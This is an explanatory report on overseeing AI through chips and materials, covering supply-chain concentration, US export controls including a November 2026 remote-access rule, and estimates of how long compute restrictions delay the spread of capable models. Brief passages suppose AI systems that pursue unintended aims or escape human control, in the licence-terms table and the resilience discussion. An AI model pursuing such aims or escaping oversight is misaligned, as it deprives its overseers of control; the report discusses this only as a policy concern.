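# What oversight of AI chips and materials is for, beyond preventing direct harm

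## What does it mean to oversee AI through chips and materials?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on physical machines. Developers *train* a model by using specialised chips to process large amounts of data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model's *weights*, until the model does its task well. *Inference* is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both need computing power, or *compute*, and happen mostly in data centres, which are industrial buildings that house thousands of AI chips and the electricity supply and cooling they need. In this report, "AI chip" means a high-end processor made for data centres, not the chips in phones or games consoles.

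AI chips are scarce, expensive and hard to make, which gives governments a way to influence AI. Governments can track, license, limit or steer the chips, the equipment and materials used to make them, and the data centres that house them. This is physical-input oversight, which researchers often call compute governance. Its most familiar purpose is to stop a particular actor from using AI to carry out an attack or cause some other direct harm, but the same controls can serve other purposes, such as slowing AI development or letting rival states check on each other.

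*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how such oversight could work. Several of its nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer. In their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to suspect that this biases the paper towards developers.

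### From materials to the data centre

AI chips start as silicon, which suppliers purify, grow into crystals and slice into thin discs called wafers. Lithography machines then use light to print circuit patterns onto the wafers. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. EUV lithography took several decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a second supplier is unlikely to appear quickly.

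The machines go to chip factories, or fabs, where there are also very few competitors. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the world's most advanced AI chips. In 2020 it held about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation and below, and Samsung held the rest. (Smaller numbers mark more advanced generations, but no longer match the size of anything on the chip.) The fabs work from other companies' designs, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Other firms assemble and test the chips, which then go into data centres. Most AI developers rent their chips over a network, and outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate that rental market.

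These market shares date from 2020 to 2023, and Sastry and colleagues treat the concentration as something that could change. Some analysts think a fab could make high-end chips without EUV, though much less efficiently. By 2023, Chinese industry had produced a 7-nanometre chip for Huawei's phones.

Governments can step in at any of these stages. US export controls already cover chipmaking equipment as well as chips. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, December 2026) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Match Act to the annual defence bill. The act would tighten limits on the tools that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may sell to China. China has leverage over materials, and it answered US chip controls with its own export controls on raw materials for chipmaking. Tracking materials could also help inspectors, because a fab that buys more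 than its declared output requires may be making undeclared chips.

### Why chips are easier to oversee than code

Sastry and colleagues rest their case on three properties of compute, and on the concentrated supply chain, which strengthens all three.

Large computing clusters can be detected from outside. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A site that size needs permits and a large grid connection, and it usually shows up on satellite images. But these signs only reveal the building, and most large data centres contain general-purpose machines that have little to do with AI. Working out what the chips are doing takes the operator's help. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites classifiers that used signals such as power draw and network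 traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against an operator who disguises the work.

Compute is also excludable. Whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it, and a chip that is busy with one user's work cannot do another's at the same time. By contrast, once a researcher publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it with almost no effort, and taking down the original does not remove the copies. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

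Finally, compute is quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips and look up how fast each one works. The usual unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a chip. Suppose that each chip in a cluster of 20,000 sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Over 90 days, the cluster performs about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who knows only the number of chips and the dates can therefore roughly estimate the largest training run the owner could have carried out.

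That ceiling matters because more training compute has tended to produce more capable models. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months from 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in thirteen years. Compute is still a rough proxy for capability. AlphaFold 2, a specialised model, predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, yet training it took fewer than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed.

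Sastry and colleagues rate the main inputs to AI, and the trained model that comes out, as follows:

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

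Few organisations can train a *frontier* model, one among the most capable of its time, and they can keep its weights private. But the weights are a file, so if someone steals them, or the developer releases them for anyone to download (an *open-weight* model), further copies cost almost nothing. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far too few to stand out. US export rules now cover chips but not model weights. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule that took effect in November 2026 formally scrapped most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export category for model weights.

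### The comparison with uranium

Advocates of chip oversight often compare it to the oversight of nuclear materials. Enriching uranium and training a model are both long, costly processes whose outputs can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Progress in both can be measured, by the level of enrichment or the number of computing operations (FLOP). Nuclear regulators record who produced material, where it went and who used it. The chip supply chain is easier to watch in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that coordinate their nuclear exports, oversees dual-use goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

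The analogy with nuclear materials is loose, as Sastry and colleagues concede. A chip corresponds to the centrifuge that enriches uranium, not to the uranium itself, and it can be reused after a training run ends. Chips also emit no radiation, so border guards can't detect them with anything like a Geiger counter.

The most obvious limit of overseeing AI through chips is that it is much less effective after a model's weights have spread than before or during training. A kilogram of enriched uranium is in one place, where an inspector can weigh it, and a reactor or bomb uses it up. A trained model can be copied any number of times without any loss to the original. Bomb designs can be copied too, but someone who steals one still has to find the material, which is the hard part. Someone who gets a model's weights skips the hard part, because the training has already happened.

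### What governments can do with it

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute into three capacities. *Visibility* is knowing who is developing and running advanced AI, and on what scale. *Allocation* is shifting computing power among actors and projects, whether by subsidy or by refusal. *Enforcement* is preventing breaches of a rule or responding to them, for example by cutting off a developer that ignores safety requirements. Five instruments come up again and again:

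- A chip registry records who owns each AI chip and where it is, so that auditors notice when chips go missing. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was preparing to pass with the same defence bill, would have the US Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.
- An export licence is a government's permission to send chips or chipmaking tools to a foreign buyer, and the government can refuse it or attach conditions. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that issues these licences, moved certain chip sales to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.
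- Customer checks oblige cloud providers to find out who is renting their chips. Under the November 2026 rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, US authorities expect exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks the ownership of its customers.
- A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A US order of 2023 set a reporting line at 10^26, until another order revoked it in January 2025.
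- A production limit would cap the number of AI chips that fabs may make in a year. It remains a proposal, and its main use would be as a brake on the whole field.

These methods differ a good deal in how ready they are. Cloud providers already hold billing records that show who used how many chips and for how long. Ansari rates customer checks as achievable in the near term, while meters built into the chips still need years of development. Ansari also points out that the European and US thresholds relied on figures that developers reported about themselves, which no one could independently confirm. Industry has begun to adopt tracking. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will make specialist AI cloud companies outside the US install software that verifies the identity and location of their chips; the software already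 covers more than 100,000 processors.

### Direct harm and the other aims

Preventing direct harm means stopping a specific use of AI, such as a cyberattack or help in making a weapon. Someone can in principle name the actor and the act, and the measure has worked if the act does not happen. Oversight's other aims, which don't depend on identifying a suspect, are to change who can build advanced AI, how fast anyone can build it, and what assurance rivals have about each other.

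Controlling chips is a clumsy way to stop a particular use. The same chip can help design a medicine or a computer virus, and a small specialised model may be dangerous yet use too little compute to attract attention. But rules on use also have gaps. Sastry and colleagues argue that regulators cannot reliably find every copy of a model, since copies run on modest hardware and anyone who steals one will ignore the rules. They also argue that some systems could do serious damage inside the company that built them, before any release. They therefore favour acting earlier, on the inputs. Heim and colleagues write that "some things are better ungoverned", and would keep the more forceful controls for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.

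A single licence shows how the aims overlap. Imagine that a cloud company in Malaysia wants to buy 20,000 AI chips from a US supplier. Since November 2026 such a sale has needed a US licence, unless the buyer belongs to a company with its headquarters in the United States. An official who cares only about direct harm would ask whether any of the buyer's customers is a hacking group or a weapons programme, and approve the sale if the answer is no. With other aims in mind, she might add quite different terms:

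| Further aim | A term she might write into the licence |
|---|---|
| Slow the spread: hold down the number of actors who can train, obtain or run a model of a given capability. | No single customer may use more than a set number of linked chips. |
| Keep unaligned systems, which pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend, from multiplying. | The operator must know what is running on every chip and be able to shut it down. |
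| Slow the frontier, so that safety work and public institutions have time to catch up. | The sale counts towards a yearly ceiling on all new chips. |
| Preserve a lead for one country or company over its rivals. | The buyer gets last year's generation and waits for the newest. |
| Make mutual restraint checkable, so that parties to an agreement can confirm that the others keep it. | Each chip carries a serial number, and inspectors from both sides may count them. |
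| Decide who gets computing power, and on what terms. | The buyer reserves part of the capacity for universities at a reduced price. |

Real rules mix these aims, though not always explicitly. BIS (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries, and the agency describes its mission as serving both national security and American leadership in technology. The rule's worldwide test is based on ownership and quantity. It requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts that amount at about 750 H100 chips. The requirement applies even without evidence that the customer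 is planning an attack. The rule makes one exception based on use, for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The aims can also conflict. If the official refuses the Malaysian company outright, she slows the spread of capable models a little and perhaps protects an American lead, but she leaves Malaysian universities with less computing power and gives rival governments nothing to inspect. Whether the refusal succeeded also depends on the aim. If she meant to stop a hacking group, and the group then rented fifty chips elsewhere and carried out its attack, the refusal failed. Those fifty chips would hardly matter if she meant to slow the spread, and delaying a buyer by a year in reaching the frontier's present capability would count as a success.

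## Why slow the spread of capable models?

A buyer who is refused a chip licence usually reaches the same capability later, so refusal only delays the spread of capable models. The argument for refusing depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use that time.

### How capabilities spread

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could correctly label 93% of the images in ImageNet, a standard test. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple model of how falling costs like these change who can do what with AI.

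Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on training. One function, f_h, converts the dollars into computing operations, and it improves as chips do more work for the same price. Another function, f_a, converts the operations into performance, such as accuracy on a test, and it improves as researchers find better training methods. Performance *p* is then:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Both functions have improved fast. The computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021. Every nine months between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for that 93% score.

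Such improvements have two effects. The *access effect* is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance, which helps everyone, including the developers who were already ahead.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors whose spending stays fixed. A large investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. A secondary actor, perhaps a company that adds AI tools to its products, has a moderate budget, and an individual has a very small one. "Capability X" appears in any model above a certain level of performance, and at first none of the three can afford to train such a model. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to afford it, then the secondary actor, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has models that perform far above the level needed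 for X, because the same improvements increased what its budget could buy.

Large investors will therefore usually be the first to encounter new capabilities, including dangerous ones. Exceptions include small specialised models in biology. Developers can also miss a capability in their own model and learn about it only after release.

In practice, spending does not stay constant. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, so the leaders pulled further ahead than efficiency gains alone would have taken them. Secrecy also helps them. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4. But leaders stop gaining where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for reading handwritten digits in the early 2000s, and everyone else catches up. Followers can also skip training if a leader releases a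 model's weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023.

### Why extra time could prevent harm

The more actors have a dangerous capability, the likelier it is that one of them will misuse it or cause an accident, and the harder it is to get them all to agree on precautions. The argument for delay runs as follows:

1. A dangerous capability first appears in the models of a few large developers, and others acquire it later.
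2. Defences against it take time to build.
3. Some harms favour the attacker, so giving defenders better models does not cancel the danger.
4. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.
5. Extra time before the capability spreads is therefore valuable, if defenders use it.

Software security in 2026 offers good evidence that defences take time. The AI developer Anthropic had built Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to 11 founding partners, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, and to 40 other organisations, so they could find and fix flaws before malicious hackers had anything similar. Just Security describes this as a head start for defenders. Anthropic expected equivalent capabilities to spread within six to eighteen months, according to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project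 Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026).

Fixing the flaws proved harder than finding them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that maintainers had patched only 75 by Anthropic's update of 22 May, and that several asked the company to send reports more slowly because they could not design fixes fast enough. Lawfare concludes that restricting access in this way can give maintainers valuable time to patch, though it also delays the benefits of new models for everyone else.

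The head start was imperfect. At least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. The security engineer Niels Provos also reproduced some of its findings by writing software to coordinate older models that anyone could rent. And Glasswing was a company's decision about its own customers and didn't involve chip controls. It is evidence that extra time is valuable to defenders, but not that chip controls can provide it.

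The value of the time gained depends on the kind of harm. In software, defenders can run the same tools as attackers and often have better access to the systems under test, and Anthropic expects defenders to win in the end. Biology may be different. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model. In that case, better frontier models offer little protection, and defences have to come from elsewhere, such as controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

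### The adaptation buffer

The *adaptation buffer* is the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes it as a limited window in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

The preparations are large projects, and many of them involve no AI. For cyberattacks, Toner suggests teaching the operators of power grids and water systems what to expect and helping them rework their security. She also suggests building the best available models into widely used defensive software and planning for recovery after a major attack. For biological weapons, her list includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines and antivirals that work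 against many pathogens. She stresses that she is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures by the point at which they interrupt the harm. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. *Avoidance* makes the attempt harder or more expensive, for example by keeping staff contact details private. *Defence* makes the attempt less likely to succeed, through staff training and software that flags suspicious messages. *Remedy* limits the damage after the criminal gets in, for example if the company has already planted false documents among the real ones.

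Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, possibly through chip controls, or by helping defenders recognise the threat earlier. To help defenders, they can test frontier models for dangerous capabilities and forecast what the next ones will do. Toner thinks the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cites OpenAI's statement that its Deep Research system was close to giving such help.

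### How much delay a restriction buys

A simple calculation shows how much a restriction on chips might add to the buffer. Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes C operations today, and that better methods divide this figure by *g* every year. After *t* years the training takes C/g^t operations. An actor that can afford B operations reaches the capability when C/g^t = B, and so:

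t = ln(C/B) / ln g

Now suppose that export controls cut the actor's compute to B/k. Replacing B with B/k gives t = ln(kC/B) / ln g. The difference between the two dates is the delay:

delay = ln k / ln g

A tenfold cut in compute delays a large company and a small one by the same time. The delay also grows slowly with the severity of the cut, so a hundredfold cut delays an actor only twice as long as a tenfold one.

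The answer then depends on *g*, the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency. In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019 developers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times less compute. Efficiency therefore improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, which makes *g* about 3. The 95% confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which gives a *g* of about 5 to 2. The estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage of training. Later stages, which turn the raw model into an assistant or teach it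 to reason through problems, have improved a good deal since then.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. To separate the effect of better methods from that of larger training runs, it uses three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family were trained by the same method and differed only in compute. On average, multiplying compute by e (about 2.7) raised capability by 0.168 points. Better methods alone added 0.297 points a year at the frontier. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297/0.168) times as much, so *g* is about 6. This estimate is very uncertain, since the three families gave values from 1 to 50.

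*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives much higher figures. The analysis picked out models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any model before them. This is close to what matters for spread, because it measures how little compute a latecomer needs to reproduce what others have already done. Fitting a line through the record-setters at each level and taking the median slope gives a *g* of 16. A weighted average of the slopes gives 60, but the weights were a matter of judgement. The author expected 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

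The following illustrative delays are based on the assumptions that *g* stays constant, that the actor's compute would otherwise have stayed constant too, and that the actor trains its own model.

| Source of the estimate | g | Compute cut by half | Compute cut tenfold | Compute cut a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3 | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 5 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
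| MIRI, median | 16 | 3 months | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 2 months | 7 months | 1.1 years |

These months add to any gap that already exists. If a follower has a hundredth of the frontier's compute and *g* is 6, it reaches a new capability about 2.6 years after the frontier does. Cutting the follower's compute tenfold increases that delay to about 3.9 years.

### How far to trust the numbers

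None of the estimates of *g* is solid. According to *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests go out of date quickly. Developers may also tune models to do well on tests, which exaggerates progress. Trend lines through record-setting models may rest on only a few points, which can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Treating that pair as a trend would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, a year. The essay's best guess is that *g* is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. A tenfold cut in compute would then delay a given capability by about one year, with a range from 7 months to more than 3 years.

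Assuming that compute stays constant overstates the delay, because most actors' budgets grow and chips get cheaper. If an actor's compute would grow by a factor *h* each year without controls, and controls hold it at a fixed fraction of what it would have been, the delay becomes ln k / (ln g + ln h). With *g* at 3 and compute doubling every year, a tenfold cut delays the actor by 1.3 years instead of 2.1.

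Other evidence suggests that the simple formula gives too short a delay for actors with very little compute, because some improvements help only in large training runs, which would make *g* smaller for those actors. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, modern methods would be more than 20,000 times as efficient, but this is a long extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at 10^18 or below. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* also found that some improvements that help large models barely help small ones, or even make them worse.

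However, better data may account for much of the progress. Developers now filter their training text carefully and generate examples for the tasks they care about. If that is the main source of efficiency, an actor with few chips may benefit nearly as much as anyone else, provided it can get the data. The evidence does not show how much each factor contributes.

The formula also doesn't cover actors who avoid training a model from scratch. Someone who downloads open weights, steals a model, or trains a smaller one on a frontier model's outputs (distillation) may reach a given capability far sooner.

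### The case for resilience instead

Critics of this approach argue that the spread of capable models cannot be stopped and that governments should focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harmful uses of AI.

Part of their case is that the task of restriction keeps growing. Bernardi and colleagues report that by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which only one company could make in 2020. Rules aimed at a fixed capability would have to cover ever smaller developers and eventually private citizens. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a model of fixed capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over the same period. If the compute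 needed for a capability falls by a factor of *g* = 3 each year, a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take about 4 × 10^22 in five years, well below the thresholds regulators have set so far.

Toner distinguishes two policy targets. One is the frontier as it moves. The largest training runs will always need a great many chips, so chip controls can affect them. The other is a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack the power grid, which gets cheaper every year. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In her view, export controls are useless for stopping someone who stacks eight chips in a basement, but they could realistically reduce the number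 of actors able to build a world-class computing cluster.

Restriction blocks good uses as well as bad ones. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a developer removing a model's knowledge of virology. That might hinder a terrorist, but it would also hinder students and scientists who study disease.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe chip export controls as a modest measure but a weak way to slow the spread of capable models, because publicly available models trail the frontier by a few months at most. They argue that stopping the spread would require a government to restrict open-weight models and perhaps paid access, and they doubt that its demands would stop there. They also worry that if a society relies on a single barrier, the discovery of a much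 cheaper way to train models would make that barrier fail all at once, with no other defenses prepared.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite computer security as their precedent. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders adopted the tools, paid outsiders to report flaws and got better at patching, and nobody had to restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was rough. For a while, fifteen-year-olds could knock major shopping sites and search engines offline.

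Supporters of delay reply that building resilience takes time, which delay provides. Pilz and colleagues argue that the success of society's defences depends on how long a harmful capability takes to spread from the large developers to malicious or irresponsible actors. The backlog of unpatched flaws under Glasswing supports this argument, because the maintainers had the reports and wanted to act on them but still could not keep up.

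The two camps are closer than they sound. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction. Toner favours limited delay, including the usual practice of keeping the newest models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, but she objects to trying to hold a capability back indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The camps disagree mainly about whether the time gained outweighs the drawbacks of restriction, and whether governments would use that time.

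The first point depends largely on how long the particular defence takes. The table's range for a tenfold cut, seven months to two years, could be long enough for a good part of a campaign to patch widely used software. It probably would not be long enough to rebuild a national power grid's control systems, or to set up vaccine production that can switch quickly to a new pathogen. A restriction might still be worthwhile in those cases if the work is already under way when the capability appears.

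Governments' record of using the extra time is discouraging. Kapoor and Narayanan describe American policy on resilience as underwhelming, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a handful of companies. A government that is slow to build resilience needs more time, but if it treats the restriction as the whole solution, it will have gained nothing when the restriction stops working.

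Neither side has a full answer for capabilities against which no good defence exists. Toner concedes that adaptation may fail if AI advances very quickly and several new threats arrive at once, and she does not offer it as a remedy for AI systems that escape human control. Pilz and colleagues think that governments may have to restrict the most dangerous capabilities outright, and should prepare to do so in advance. But by the table's estimates, even a hundredfold cut in compute would delay an actor by only about one to four years.

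## How much does controlling chips slow that spread in practice?

The estimates of delay depend on two assumptions, that a restriction cuts an actor's compute and that the actor then trains its own model. US controls on AI chips, which began in October 2022, are the main test of both assumptions, and neither has held up well. By 2026 anyone could download a model only months behind the best closed ones. Several of the leading open-weight developers were Chinese companies, the main target of the controls.

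### How far behind open-weight models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models take about four months to match a closed model's score on Epoch's index of combined test results. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to seven months for cyber skills alone.

These lags are usually measured from release dates. Developers often use a model internally first, or share it with a few partners as Anthropic did with Mythos, so the real lag is probably longer. Followers may also tune their models to the tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is.

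An average also hides large differences between tasks. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an assessment that AISI and its US counterpart published on 23 July 2026. It covered Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test simulated an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times in ten. Another test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The most capable closed models ran code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

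The open-weight model can complete the network test, but not reliably. An attacker with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the browser test, repeated attempts might not help at all. The comparison is also limited because the network was poorly defended and ten attempts is a small sample. In addition, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the scores suggest.

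### What the US controls were for

The early controls concerned China's armed forces more than the spread of models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) later said the October 2022 rules were meant to restrict exports that would advance China's military modernisation and surveillance. In December 2024 it added controls on China's ability to make advanced chips, citing weapons systems and the military uses of AI (BIS, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024).

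The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 went much further. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to keep advanced models away from malicious actors while giving trustworthy foreign buyers access to those models and to the chips for training them. In *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an episode of the podcast ChinaTalk, Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND explained that the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips freely, China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none, and everyone else could buy under conditions.

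TechRepublic's *US Chip Export Rule Proposes Limits to Thwart Chinese GPUs* reported that under the rule, most countries in the middle group could import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or twice as many if their governments signed a security agreement. Approved buyers could get up to 320,000 over two years. The rule also required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but it exempted open-weight models. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the rule did not inhibit their publication in any way.

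The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, in the week it was due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled American innovation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. Chipmakers had warned that it would push other countries towards Chinese suppliers, and the European Commission objected that it put some EU member states in the second tier. BIS never enforced the rule, so there is no evidence on whether worldwide quotas would have slowed the spread of models.

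The administration then eased the controls on China itself. In December 2025 it authorised sales of Nvidia's H200, a high-end AI chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. To get a licence under the BIS rule of January 2026, exporters had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, that production for China would not take factory capacity away from American buyers' orders, and that the recipient had adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. None of these conditions concerned whether the buyer would publish the weights of the models it trained.

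### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the best chips could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips, far out of proportion to their economies. On ChinaTalk, the analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia alone was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

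The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a response to this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives its purpose as undermining the ability of companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on US chips. (The text calls AI "Super Intelligence", the administration's preferred term.) Suppose that the Malaysian cloud company wants to buy 20,000 chips and rent 1,000 of them to a developer with a parent company in Shanghai. The rule then works as follows:

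1. The supplier considers the destination. Chips for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whatever their use, because BIS sees a higher risk that someone will divert them. A buyer with a US parent is exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.
2. The supplier considers the use. For a data centre anywhere in the world, it needs a licence if it knows that companies with headquarters in Macau or in an arms-embargoed country, such as China, will get access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance. Linked data centres that share their work count as one.
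3. The supplier asks who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the restricted use. A customer from elsewhere can also trigger the rule, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out, if it trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.
4. The duty continues after delivery. If the cloud company starts with local customers and later switches to the Shanghai developer, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs its permission, even though no chip has moved.
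5. Data centres that already rent out this much computing power to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

BIS decides applications case by case. The data-centre control has no exemption for American operators, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

Total processing performance is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 990 × 16 = 15,840 units. Twelve million units equal 757 chips, close to the figure of about 750 that The Vanguard USA relayed.

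If each of 750 H100s sustains 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, some well-known amounts of training compute would take this long:

| Amount of training compute | FLOP | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, from 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 12 days |
| The threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 13 months |
| The Diffusion Rule's threshold for weights | 10^26 | 11 years |

The limit is therefore high enough for substantial research but too low for a training run at today's frontier. WilmerHale calls it notably low, since the Diffusion Rule let exporters send a customer more than twice as much without a licence.

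The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. It also supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access. The House passed that bill, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, but it hasn't become law. BIS now says a 2023 rule already restricted such rentals where a Chinese company was the main user. A successful court challenge could remove part of the new control before anyone learns whether it works.

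### Why models spread further than chips

The biggest gap in these US rules is that none of them stops a developer from publishing its model's weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they fit in the memory of about 35 H100s, so the 750 chips that a Chinese company may rent without triggering the data-centre control could hold about 20 copies. A university or a criminal group would need only one copy, which takes about 35 chips.

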